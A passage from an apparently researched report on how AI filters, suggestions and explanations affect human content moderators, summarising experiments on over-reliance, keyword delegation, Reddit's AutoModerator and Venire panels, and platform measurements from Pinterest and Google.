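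The order in which moderators saw the versions probably explains some of the individual differences. Of the nine moderators who saw the tagged version first, two were faster with tags and three were slower. Of the 16 who saw it later, seven were faster with tags and none were slower. Calabrese and colleagues suspect that moderators needed time to get used to the posts, which came from a public research dataset. Nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from their usual work, for instance in slang and topics. The order shouldn't have biased the average much, because about equal numbers started with each version.

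A more important limit is that people wrote the explanations, not a model. The best available model for producing such tags scored only about 53% on a standard measure of accuracy, and the researchers worried that its mistakes would hide the effect of good explanations. They therefore used tags from human annotators and added errors at a fixed rate. In each version, 80% of the posts were violations with a correct explanation, 10% were violations with a wrong explanation, and 10% were harmless posts wrongly explained as violations.

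The researchers edited the planted errors to make them plausible. For example, one harmless post repeated the insult that women are scum and replied "Shut up". The correct tags included one that marked the reply as a rejection of the insult. The planted version left out that tag, which made the post look like an attack.

The flags were therefore right 90% of the time, compared with 12% and 3.5% in the two example queues. The result shows how mostly correct explanations can affect moderators' judgments when false alarms are rare. Even so, moderators who noticed the inaccurate tags complained about them.

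The wrong explanations don't seem to have misled the moderators. Their accuracy didn't change significantly on the harmless posts, for which the experiment collected 2,000 judgements per version. If the researchers pooled these judgements, the test should have detected a change of about three percentage points. The result for wrongly explained violations is less reassuring, because a moderator who blindly trusted the tags would still have judged every one of those posts correctly.

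Moderators also said they sometimes still had to read the whole post to understand the context of a tagged phrase. In their normal work, they were most often unsure because of slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural background. A short written note could supply this information, which tags can't, but written explanations have misled people in other experiments.

### Written explanations for the wrong answer

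A language model can write an argument that a post is hateful or that it is harmless, depending on what it is asked to explain. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3 write both kinds of argument for 100 tweets. They then asked 2,400 crowdworkers to rate the tweets' hatefulness from 1 to 5, apparently one tweet each. Some saw the tweet alone, while others also saw one argument, both arguments or a note on the tweet's context.

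| | Tweets labelled harmless | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argument that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argument that the tweet is harmless | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |

These ratings are for short, direct arguments. Arguments for the wrong answer moved the average by about 0.4 to 0.5 points. When the researchers told GPT-3 to reason step by step, its arguments for the wrong answer had smaller effects, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect the model had to invent convoluted reasons, which people found unconvincing. Newer models may be better at defending a wrong answer at length.

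Wang and colleagues also report that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. That figure probably overstates the harm, because it counts tweets for which the majority of three people who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three who didn't. Two groups of three would sometimes disagree even without explanations, especially since the dataset's original annotators had split on half of these tweets. The researchers didn't repeat the test without explanations to see how often this happened. Some of the changed labels may have been corrections. The average ratings are better evidence, because they moved in the direction of the argument.

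Showing both arguments left the average ratings almost unchanged, but it gives the moderator much more to read. The step-by-step pairs averaged 173 words, far longer than a tweet, and 69 of the 300 people who received them didn't scroll to the end. Some may have read only the first argument, that the tweet was hateful.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people follow a model's predictions more often, largely on items where the model was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, and people who read the most persuasive explanations were much slower, though their times varied widely.

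In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave crowdworkers a language model's suggested labels, without explanations, for subjective tasks. The crowdworkers became more confident and their labels shifted strongly towards the suggestions, but they worked no faster.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored language models against the assisted labels, and the models appeared more accurate than they had against labels from people working alone. The same could happen on a platform that judges its filter by moderators' decisions. If suggestions sway moderators, the filter will look better than it is, and the company may feel justified in showing the filter's suggestions more prominently.

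### How the error rate changes which explanation is best

Over-reliance can be hard to see in overall accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read a language model's explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy was still 81%, compared with 83% for people who read relevant passages and 86% for those who had the full article. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

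The explanation reduced overall accuracy only slightly because people who read it accepted nearly every answer, and 70% of the answers were correct. The published averages imply that they accepted 98% of the correct answers, compared with 91% for people given the article and 84% for people given the passages.

The acceptance rates from the experiment would produce very different results in queues with other shares of correct answers, as the table shows.

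| Share of AI answers that are correct | Accuracy with full article | Accuracy with passages | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 76% | 81% | 47% |
| 70%, as in the experiment | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| 95% | 90% | 84% | 95% |

On these figures, the explanation gives the most accurate decisions only if the AI is right more than about 82% of the time. At 12%, the precision of the shorter example queue, it would make decisions much less accurate. The real effect would probably be smaller, because people who saw so many wrong answers would become suspicious. But a platform that tests explanations on mostly correct flags could easily conclude that they are safe, and then use them in a queue where too many flags are wrong.

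Irons and colleagues also measured mental effort, using four questions from a standard workload questionnaire. On a scale from 0 to 20, people rated their workload at 11.6 with the article, 9.7 with the passages and 9.5 with the explanation. The passages reduced effort about as much as the explanation did, but people who saw the passages accepted far fewer wrong answers. People were about equally confident in their judgements in all three groups, so those who missed the most errors seemed unaware that they were doing worse.

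For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the type of supporting information made no significant difference to accuracy. For complex answers, such as lists and summaries, people with the explanation were significantly less accurate than people with the full article. A moderator deciding whether a long video amounts to false advertising may face a similar problem, because the evidence is spread over many statements.

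Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, recruited 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose which provision of German law each post broke. One group saw a single provision suggested by an AI, with a reason, another saw AI arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no help. Each participant saw two illegal posts, and in the two groups with help, the AI was wrong about one of them.

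| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |
| Right provision when the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference when the AI was right could be due to chance, but the difference when it was wrong is far too large to be. If the percentages are accurate, a single suggestion leads to more correct choices only when the AI is wrong less than about 14% of the time.

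People were more likely to follow the AI when its error was plausible, such as confusing the similar offences of incitement to hatred and incitement to crime, than when it suggested an irrelevant law. This is a concern for moderation because a good filter's false alarms are likely to be plausible.

Participants who saw arguments on both sides didn't write better reasons for their reports. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 91.7% of them asked for severe action, such as removing the post or suspending the account, compared with 81.5% of those who saw a single suggestion, though that difference could also be chance.

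Both this experiment and the one by Wang and colleagues suggest that arguments on both sides make people harder to mislead. But people spent an extra 32 seconds on each report, longer than a Snapchat moderator's average review, which makes such arguments hard to fit into ordinary moderation. They make more sense for appeals and other difficult cases than for a queue of short posts.

### When disagreeing with the AI takes more work

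The design of the review screen can also affect how often people overrule a suggestion. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 crowdworkers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. For each of ten tables, participants judged whether a figure supposedly extracted by an AI was correct. Half of them also had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong.

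People who had to enter a value accepted more wrong figures, which Beck and colleagues present as a danger of making corrections harder. However, they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. There was no clear difference in accuracy in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. Having to find the right value may have stopped some people from rejecting a figure on a vague suspicion.

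In moderation, the extra work may instead push people to reject flags. Moderators at the company that Tang and colleagues studied had to document every violation, so clearing a flagged video was probably less work than upholding the flag, which gave tired moderators a reason to let violations through. Beck and colleagues propose having some people judge whether a suggestion is right and others correct the wrong ones. This division of work could help with either problem. One moderator could decide whether a post breaks a rule, and another could document the violation.

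People caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could catch only by applying the definitions in the instructions. Flags that misapply a policy are more like this last type. A moderator can see at once that a supposed weapon is an umbrella, but has to know the rules to see that a real weapon falls under an exception for museums.

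People with more negative attitudes to AI caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. Participants whose first three AI suggestions were all wrong did about as well on the remaining seven as those whose first three were all right. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help, but it was only £0.75, and few people could expect to win it.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it shows how screen design affects reliance on them, but not whether people would have been more accurate on their own.

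### Good suggestions with an AI label

Advice can introduce new biases even when it is good. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, studied disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site where volunteers help settle such cases. Fifty people, nearly all experienced users of such platforms, each judged 70 disputes. Half of them also saw suggested verdicts with reasons. The researchers had written these suggestions based on the votes and comments of Dianping's volunteers, but told participants that an AI had produced them.

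To measure bias, the researchers changed the wording or presentation of a dispute but kept its core facts the same, for example by adding a threat, a refund offer or a dead link. They then compared people's verdicts on the changed and original versions. When people saw no suggestions, five of the ten kinds of change significantly increased support for the business: appeals to platform rules, threats, offers of compensation, technical language and padding.

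Suggestions reduced four of these effects, and technical language no longer made a significant difference. When a statement contained a threat, for instance, support for the customer was 12.1 percentage points higher among people who saw suggestions. In interviews, participants said the suggestions helped them focus on the main points of the dispute.

But suggestions strengthened the effect of appeals to rules. In those disputes, support for the business was 8.3 points higher among people who saw suggestions. Links also began to sway people, even though they were empty. One participant trusted them more because of "the verification by AI", although nobody had verified anything. A moderator could similarly assume that a filter had checked a claim in a flagged post when it had only matched some words.

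Reasons why one side was wrong significantly shifted people's verdicts, but reasons why the other side was right did not. Participants said that criticism exposed flaws in an argument, while supporting reasons mostly repeated what they already thought.

With 25 people in each group and ten kinds of change, some of these differences could be due to chance. Many of the disputes have no clear right answer, so a smaller bias doesn't prove that the verdicts were better. Because the suggestions were carefully written, the experiment can't show how people would respond to a model that was often wrong.

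### Comparing the experiments

| | Participants | Task | AI errors | Time measured | Accuracy measured | Effort measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calabrese and colleagues | 25 moderators | Judge hateful posts | 10% false flags, 10% wrong reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,400 crowdworkers | Rate hateful tweets | Arguments for both answers | No | Only as changes in labels | No |
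| Irons and colleagues | 162 crowdworkers | Check facts from articles | 30% | Correct judgements only | Yes | Yes |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | 450 members of the public | Report illegal posts | 50% of illegal posts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 crowdworkers | Check emissions figures | Four of the seven scored figures | Yes | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | 50 platform users | Judge disputes | None planted | No | No | No |

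Only the Snapchat experiment used professional moderators, and it found no sign that wrong explanations misled them. This could be because they were professionals, because the experiment had fewer errors than most of the others, or because it used tags instead of persuasive prose.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring, compared tutors with crowdworkers on questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, and its results suggest that expertise helps only somewhat. When they saw only the AI's label, the tutors got 66% of these questions wrong and the crowdworkers 75.5%. Some would have made these mistakes without the AI, but people who saw no suggestions did significantly better. When participants saw only the AI's reasoning, tutors and crowdworkers didn't differ significantly.

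None of the six experiments in the table reports how long people took when they disagreed with the AI. Irons and colleagues reported times only for correct judgements, which include both accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Sekwenz and colleagues compared times only for posts on which the AI was right. Li and colleagues interviewed some participants about disagreement. A few said they had questioned the AI and kept their own verdict, but the researchers didn't report how long this took.

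Calabrese and colleagues came closest to measuring the burden on moderators. They timed moderators on every post and knew which explanations were wrong, but for the posts with wrong explanations they compared only accuracy, not time. They also discarded unusually long and short times, which may have removed the few long hesitations. However, they discarded similar numbers in all three versions, so explanations probably didn't cause many additional long pauses. They have published the moderators' judgements, and if the data include times, someone could still compare how long moderators took when the explanations were wrong.

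The answer would affect where tags are worth using. Suppose moderators disagreed with the tenth of flags that were false, and the tags added 6 seconds to each of those reviews. The tags must then have saved about 2.2 seconds on each of the remaining posts to produce the average saving of 1.34 seconds. They would slow moderators down overall in any queue where more than about a quarter of flags were false. If the tags added no time to reviews of false flags, they would save time in any queue.

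Beck and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that rejecting a figure takes little more time than accepting it. Their participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on correct ones. Given their overall accuracy, participants probably rejected about two thirds of the wrong figures and a third of the correct ones. If each rejection had taken 12 seconds longer than an acceptance, as in the earlier example about moderators, the wrong figures should have taken about four seconds longer on average than the correct ones.

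This comparison is rough because the wrong and correct figures mostly came from different tables. Checking a number is also different from doubting one's own judgement. Participants saw the AI's figure before working out their own, so many may have rejected it without feeling torn between two answers.

A better test would record both the decision and the time for each item. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does this in an experiment on AI advice about German listings, recording whether participants followed or overrode the advice and how many seconds they spent on each listing. But participants had to stay on each page for at least 20 seconds, so the recorded times would not show a short hesitation over any listing they could have judged faster.

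## Trials of rules set in advance and of panel decisions

In the experiments on suggestions, people had to weigh a model's answer against their own for every item. A platform can spare moderators some of that work by having them decide in advance where to trust the model, or by letting several moderators vote on contested posts.

### Trusting the model on chosen words

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested a method in which people choose keywords before the model starts work. The platform then acts on the model's verdict only for comments that contain at least one of those keywords. It can send the other comments to a person or another model, though in the experiment nothing happened to them.

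For example, a moderator searches for the word "you" and sees the comments that contain it, each with the model's label. The moderator reads some of those labelled toxic, finds that nearly all are personal attacks, and adds "you" to the list. The system then reports any comment that contains "you" and that the model labels toxic. It ignores "thank you for the correction", but it also misses any attack that doesn't use the word.

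Suppose that half of 20,000 comments contain "you", and that 2,400 of the 20,000 are toxic, 1,500 of them with "you" and 900 without.

| | Report every comment with "you" | Model alone | Model, only on comments with "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments reported | 10,000 | 2,200 | 1,300 |
| Toxic comments among them | 1,500 | 1,750 | 1,150 |
| False alarms | 8,500 | 450 | 150 |
| Precision | 15% | 80% | 88% |
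| Toxic comments missed | 900 | 650 | 1,250 |

These numbers are invented, but "you" was one of the most effective rules anyone chose for Wikipedia comments, because the model was good at telling attacks from ordinary replies.

In this example, delegation raises 300 fewer false alarms than the model alone but misses 600 more toxic comments. More keywords would narrow the gap, but the combination can never report a toxic comment that the model alone would miss. Lai and colleagues did not measure recall, arguing that volunteer moderators often lack the time to pursue every toxic comment. This argument is fair for a small community but weak for a platform that has to catch threats.

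In return, moderators check the model once per keyword instead of once per comment. They also learn how often its flags are right for a particular kind of comment, which they need to know when they disagree with a flag. But learning this properly takes a lot of reading. If a moderator checks 20 comments that the model labelled toxic and agrees with 18 of the labels, the true precision could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. People in the experiment spent about a minute on each rule.

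### What 240 crowdworkers chose

Lai and colleagues recruited 240 crowdworkers and excluded six who did badly on simple test questions. Half worked with Wikipedia comments like those in the model's training data, and the other half with comments from a Reddit hate speech dataset, on which the model's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell from about 0.8 to 0.6.

Each participant had to write at least ten rules. A quarter saw no model output and wrote manual rules, which report every comment containing a chosen word. The rest saw the model's labels. Some also saw highlights on the words behind each toxic label, and some saw the highlights and a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often. Participants earned ten cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost ten cents for every 100 harmless ones.

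The delegation rules were more precise than the model alone on both sets of comments. On Wikipedia, they also beat manual rules, as the model alone did. On Reddit, they did no better than manual rules. Two insults were such reliable signs of toxicity there that reporting every comment containing either one worked at least as well as using the model.

Part of the gain over the model alone may come from keywords selecting comments that are more often toxic, rather than from people spotting where the model is reliable. Toxicity is more prevalent among comments with swear words, which can raise precision even if the model's error rates stay the same.

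The participants also judged the model's accuracy poorly. They had no figures for it, and their confidence in the model was not significantly lower on Reddit, where the model did much worse. This is a serious weakness in an arrangement that depends on people knowing when to trust the model.

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved the rules. People who saw the list of words wrote rules fastest, apparently because they copied from it. On Reddit, 59% of them chose the f-word, which people there often use without attacking anyone. The word wasn't among the ten most common choices of people writing manual rules. Taken together, the rules from people who saw the list were less precise than manual rules on Reddit. Explanations can also mislead people about single posts, but a badly chosen keyword affects every later comment that contains it.

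Participants rated the mental demand of the task at 3.15 out of 5 on average, with no significant difference between the groups. Deciding where to trust the model was apparently no more demanding than writing ordinary keyword rules. But the participants were crowdworkers in a single short session, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that moderators know their communities' language far better.

### A subreddit that had the model switched off

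Lai and colleagues also tried a version of their model on a live subreddit, a Reddit community run by volunteer moderators. The model reported every comment it predicted to be toxic, without any keyword rules. The moderators asked the researchers to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

The paper mentions this in one sentence and gives no figures. On the Reddit test comments, even a threshold of 0.93 gave a precision of 58%, or about two false alarms for every three correct flags. A live subreddit probably has a smaller share of toxic comments than a hate speech dataset, so the moderators may have seen a much higher share of false alarms.

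In the alarm experiments, people who could check alarms tolerated them even when nine in ten were false. But they had no other way to find faults, whereas a subreddit has user reports and often its own keyword rules. Volunteers can also refuse a tool that wastes their time, which employees usually can't. The moderators' request is good evidence that false alarms can make a filter worse than useless to the people who review its flags. It isn't evidence that they struggled to decide whether the model was right, since they may have dismissed most of its flags at a glance.

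### AutoModerator's readable rules

Many subreddits filter posts with AutoModerator, a program that applies rules the moderators write, such as "remove any post containing this word". Its decisions are far less opaque than a neural network's, because a moderator who doubts a decision can read the rule and see what it matched. If opacity were the main problem, AutoModerator should create little extra work.

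For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues spent over a year as Reddit moderators and interviewed 16 others about the site's automoderator. All 16, whose subreddits included some of the site's most popular, relied on the program, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019). It removes banned words without fail and spares moderators some of the most unpleasant posts. Robert Peck, who moderates two large image forums, called it "my most powerful tool", even though it can't analyse images and has to go by titles and patterns typical of spam.

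But the rules don't account for how someone is using a word. In 2016, a rule against obscene language would have caught posts discussing the language in Donald Trump's remark about grabbing a woman's genitals. Users then have to ask moderators to restore such posts. Removals of all kinds took down about 17.4 million Reddit posts between March and October 2018. If 1% were mistakes, moderators would have had 174,000 posts to restore. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) likewise describes how moderators often have to review what AutoModerator has flagged or deleted and deal with complaints.

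Moderators also have to maintain the rules. Lai and colleagues cite interviews by Jhaver and colleagues as showing a need for tools to audit the rules. *ModSandbox* (2022) describes moderators correcting the rules' errors by hand, approving innocent posts and removing those the rules missed, or rewriting the rules. In its surveys and interviews, moderators had trouble estimating what a new rule would do before they turned it on, and working out how to fix one that made mistakes. So even people who can read a rule may be unable to predict how many false alarms it will raise.

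AutoModerator therefore eases only one of two burdens that usually come together with a neural network. Its readable rules make a false alarm easy to understand, and the moderator can prevent the next one by editing the rule, but a person still has to undo each false alarm. The rules also become harder to understand if a subreddit accumulates hundreds of them written by people who have left.

Total human work may even grow. *The Effects of Machine-powered Platform Governance*, a study of 156 subreddits, found that volunteers did more moderation after delegating some of it to machines. This is weak evidence that automation created the extra work, because some of it could be work volunteers had previously lacked time for, and subreddits may automate just when they are getting busier.

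Reddit is testing a successor to AutoModerator that combines rules set in advance with a language model's assessment of each post. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), the model assesses whether a post breaks the intent of a rule written in plain language, and Reddit plans for this and other tools to eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement functions. Social Media Today reports that moderators choose which rules to enforce automatically. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), they can also try a rule on old posts, choose whether matches are sent to the review queue or removed immediately, and read logs of why the system acted.

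Rules Hub resembles conditional delegation, but with whole rules instead of keywords. Trying a rule on old posts also addresses the difficulty moderators described for *ModSandbox*. But moderators can no longer predict the system's decisions by reading the rule, because the model has to interpret it. More than 700 communities have tested Rules Hub, though Reddit says it isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. The launch reports include no error rates or review times, so they don't show whether it saves moderators work.

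### When moderators disagree with each other

Moderators of the same community often disagree about whether a post breaks a rule, although this report has so far assumed that a flagged post either does or doesn't. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) starts from this disagreement and cites two studies in which moderators reviewed comments from large subreddits. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of comments in one study and 13% in the other. When the researchers compared the moderators' judgements with the subreddits' actual decisions, the disagreement rates were 26% and 28%.

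The rates for pairs imply that each moderator is in the minority on about 7% to 13% of comments, assuming that moderators depart from the majority view independently and equally often on every comment. A filter that always matched the majority would contradict an individual moderator that often, and it would be "right" in those cases only in the sense that most of the team would have voted the same way.

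Koshy and colleagues go further and call their moderation task "purely subjective". The model is correct only if it predicts how people will decide, and it has no information that the moderator lacks. They conclude that moderators should use the model's predictions to anticipate colleagues' votes, but ignore those predictions when forming their own opinions. On this account, the earlier Bayes' rule calculation still works, but it gives the chance that the team would remove the post.

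Panel votes suit some conflicts much better than others. One moderator testing Venire wondered whether calling another user a Marxist was an insult, since some people wouldn't mind the label. More evidence about the comment wouldn't settle that, so a vote is a reasonable way to decide. But three moderators who can't recognise the turtle in the sales video can't determine by voting whether it belongs to a protected species, which is a question of fact.

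### How Venire assigns panels

Venire adds to Reddit's review queue a model, trained on the log of past decisions, that predicts how each moderator on the team would vote on a new case. A moderator votes to approve or remove the comment and chooses whether to start a panel. If they do, the case stays in the queue until a set number of colleagues have voted, and the majority decides. Moderators can't see how others voted until they have voted themselves.

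The system recommends a panel if it predicts that neither side would have the support of at least 70% of the team. It also shows a warning if it predicts that at least 80% of the team would disagree with the decision the moderator just entered.

Before building their system, Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight moderators. Six wanted consistent decisions, but five thought disagreements were rare in their communities. One, who moderates the debate forum r/ChangeMyView, pointed out that moderators seldom learn of each other's decisions, so disagreements could easily go unnoticed. Five worried about workload, and three about delay, because a decision that takes three days may come after everyone has stopped reading the post. One doubted that consensus was worth the effort for volunteers with jobs and children.

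The researchers then simulated panels using about 107,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each rated for toxicity by five people. They held back 15% of the comments for the test. They used one rating, picked at random, as the first moderator's decision. For cases sent to a panel, they drew a second rating, and a third if the first two differed. They counted a decision as consistent if it matched the majority of the five raters.

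The best method sent to panels the cases where the first decision was furthest from the majority the model predicted. With just over 30% of cases going to panels, decisions were about as consistent as if every case had gone to one. Choosing the cases with the most predicted disagreement barely improved consistency. Panels are better at correcting a lone dissenter than at settling a close split. If five raters split four to one, one rater chosen at random matches the majority 80% of the time, and a panel of three drawn from the five always does. If they split three to two, a panel raises the figure only from 60% to 70%.

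In a second test, closer to real moderation, 34 crowdworkers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness and hostility. The researchers trained the model on 3,280 comments with one label each, because a moderation log usually records only one decision per case. On 200 test comments, they had to send about 60% of cases to panels to get nearly the full benefit.

The model was 62% accurate at predicting whether raters would largely agree, the same as people. Always predicting agreement would have been almost as accurate, at about 61%, since the published figures imply that about 39% of the comments split the raters. Still, choosing panels with the model worked better than choosing them at random.

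### What moderators did with the predictions

In the last study, six moderators from other subreddits spent about 20 minutes each with Venire, pretending to be new moderators of r/ChangeMyView and thinking aloud. They judged user-reported comments using a model trained on the subreddit's real decisions. All six started panels when they were unsure. Five considered starting a panel when the model's prediction differed from their own view, but only two considered it because the model predicted that the team would be split. Four took the model's agreement with them as a reason not to start a panel.

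With this system, a moderator who disagrees with a model can record their vote and let colleagues decide, instead of having to work out who is right. As newcomers, five of the six participants found it helpful, and one liked being able to act on every case in the queue, even those where their opinion was weak. Without it, a Reddit moderator may read a hard case and leave it for someone else, who has to start again.

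The predictions may still have influenced the moderators' votes. Three said the model didn't sway them, and two tried to decide before looking at it. But one said that if they were unsure and its prediction seemed certain, they would probably follow it and skip the panel. Koshy and colleagues advise against this use, which also means that no second person sees the case if the moderator and the model make the same mistake. The researchers acknowledge that moderators could be biased without noticing, and their study had no comparison group that worked without predictions.

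### What panels cost

A three-person panel needs one more review than a single moderator's decision if it stops when the first two members agree, and two more if they disagree. Sending 30% of cases to panels therefore adds 30% to 60% to the number of reviews, and sending 60% adds 60% to 120%. If every review took the same time, the 113-hour hate speech queue in the earlier example would need another 34 to 68 hours with 30% of cases sent to panels, and another 68 to 136 hours with 60%. With three votes per panel, Venire would be at the top of these ranges because it waits for all the votes.

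A panel also takes more time than the hesitation it replaces. If disagreeing with the model adds 12 seconds to a review, as in the earlier example, two more votes at 18 seconds each add 36. The case for panels is that they make decisions more consistent, and perhaps that moderators who discover disagreements can clarify the rule and avoid later ones. Koshy and colleagues had not yet tried Venire in a live community, so they couldn't test whether that happens.

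Panels would be a poor response to a filter with many false alarms. At a precision of 12%, the moderator in the earlier example disagrees with 81% of flags. Starting a panel for each would add about 184 hours to the 113-hour queue, mostly to confirm that the posts were harmless. Venire avoids this by predicting colleagues' votes instead of treating every rejected flag as a dispute. This works only if the model can identify the cases on which they would all agree.

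## Measurements from platforms' own systems

Koshy and colleagues could not test Venire in a live community, but large platforms often change their filters and review tools and can measure the effect on real queues. Some publish the results. Their engineers mostly measure what the company pays for or is held accountable for, such as the cost of review or the number of people who saw a violation, so readers usually have to infer the effect on moderators.

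### PinSieve and the items that skip review

Pinterest's PinSieve, which Gao and colleagues described in 2026, handles posts that simpler models can't classify confidently. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, scores each one. Posts with low scores skip review, and moderators see the rest. PinSieve looks for a type of low-quality content rather than for threats or hate speech, so a miss probably does less harm than most of those discussed so far.

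Pinterest ran the model alongside its predecessor for three weeks before letting it make decisions. The automatic pass rate, the share of doubtful items that skip review, rose from 20.48% to 41.99%. The estimated miss rate, the share of low-quality items that skip review, fell slightly and was about 13%.

Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 doubtful items are low quality.

| | Previous model | PinSieve |
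|---|---|---|
| Items that skip review | 2,048 | 4,199 |
| Items moderators review | 7,952 | 5,801 |
| Low-quality items among them | about 2,610 | about 2,610 |
| False alarms among them | about 5,340 | about 3,190 |
| Precision of the queue | 33% | 45% |

PinSieve saves moderators about 2,150 reviews, or 27%. Because the number of misses barely changed, nearly all of these reviews would have been false alarms, whatever the true share of low-quality items. This is good evidence that a better filter can spare moderators much of the work of reviewing false alarms without missing more low-quality items.

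Reviewer productivity rose by 25.7%, from 1.205 to 1.515 on Pinterest's scale. Moderators found about as many low-quality items in 27% fewer reviews. If the scale counts those items per hour, productivity would have risen by 37% had the average review taken the same time. The smaller rise would mean that the average review took about 9% longer, possibly because the remaining items were harder. But the scale may measure something else, and other changes at Pinterest could also have affected the productivity figure.

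Operating costs fell by 16.2%, a smaller drop than in the number of reviews, perhaps because the larger model costs more to run. Results also arrived on the same day instead of the next.

The final model did worse on the live queue than on stored data, where it passed 46.90% of items and missed 8.71% of the low-quality ones. On the live queue, it passed fewer items and missed a larger share of the low-quality ones. The two sets may have differed in difficulty, but the gap is a reason for caution about companies' offline results, which make up much of what they publish.

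### The audit behind the miss rate

Gao and colleagues estimate the miss rate with the inverse propensity weighting described earlier. If *q* is an item's chance of getting a label, then

$$\text{estimated miss rate} = \frac{\sum_{\text{low-quality items found in the audit}} 1/q_i}{\sum_{\text{all low-quality items found}} 1/q_i}$$

In the example, 390 low-quality items skip review. If auditors check a tenth of the passed items, they find about 39 of these. Dividing 39 by the 2,649 low-quality items that people found would give a miss rate of 1.5%. Counting each of the 39 as ten, in both the numerator and the denominator, gives the correct rate of 13%.

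An audit of that size would leave the estimate uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so a slight fall in the miss rate could easily be due to chance. Pinterest also caps very large weights so that one unusual find can't dominate the result. The cap makes the estimate steadier but probably a little too low, because the largest weights belong to passed items that auditors rarely check.

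How Pinterest gets its labels also affects retraining. Gao and colleagues simulated six months of monthly updates in which the lower-scoring half of the items skipped review. Without retraining, the model missed an average of 21.7% of low-quality items. Retraining on a random sample of labelled items reduced this to 17.7%, and retraining on a mixture that also included uncertain and recent items reduced it to 13.3%.

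A model retrained on its known mistakes missed 72% of low-quality items in the last month of data, compared with 16% for one retrained on a random sample. Moderators mainly see items the model has escalated, so most of the mistakes they correct are false alarms. A model retrained only on those corrections may learn to let too many low-quality items through.

Gao and colleagues also had a larger model write reasons for the labels, which they used to train PinSieve. In a spot check, 7.8% of the reasons were unfaithful. About 44% of those seemed to result from a wrong human label and 39% from an error by the model that wrote them. People were therefore at fault about as often as the model here, though this is only a small piece of evidence about who is right when the two disagree.

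### Google's hints for long videos

PinSieve's results concern which items reach moderators. In 2022, Deodhar and colleagues measured what happened when Google showed moderators a model's findings. The moderators had to mark each violating segment of a video and identify which of hundreds of policies it broke. They rarely had time to watch a long video in full, so two moderators could watch different parts and reach different decisions.

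The hints came from models trained on segments that moderators had already marked. The software moved a short window along the video one frame at a time and predicted from the images and sound which policies each window broke. In the first version, moderators saw the prediction scores as line graphs under the video, the kind of display that Tang and colleagues had rejected as too cluttered. To limit the clutter, Google showed graphs for only seven policies.

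The second version covered 18 policies and marked suspicious segments instead. For each policy, the software used the threshold that caught the most violations while keeping precision at 40% or more. It merged nearby segments, ranked them by their scores and how serious the violation would be, and showed only the highest-ranked ones. Moderators could accept or reject each segment. Rejections gave the model clearer examples of harmless footage than segments moderators had left unmarked, which they might not have watched.

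The researchers tested the hints by having two ordinary moderators and one experienced quality reviewer judge each video, and they treated the reviewer's decision as correct. Precision and recall in the table describe the ordinary moderators' decisions, not the model's flags. All the changes are relative, so a 10% gain could mean a rise from 50% to 55%.

| | First version compared with no hints | Second version compared with first |
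|---|---|---|
| Precision, all videos | +9.8% | +10.0% |
| Recall, all videos | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| Precision, videos with hints | +4.2% | +7.0% |
| Recall, videos with hints | +3.6% | +14.3% |
| Disagreement with the experienced reviewer, videos with hints | −15.7% | −32.3% |

Some of these changes are too small to trust. Very few of the 3,456 videos in the first comparison on live traffic broke a rule. If 1% did, or about 35 videos, a 1.4% gain in recall would be less than one video. The larger changes are more convincing. Precision also rose in Google's test, meaning that moderators' decisions to act became more reliable. This is useful because VideoModerator's field pilot didn't measure wrongful removals.

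The first version reduced review time by 14% on videos longer than ten minutes and by 20% on those longer than half an hour. With the second version, reviews took 3% longer than with the first, but moderators marked exact segments in 9% more of the violating videos and submitted 24% more segments per video. They seem to have spent some of the saved time on more detailed labels.

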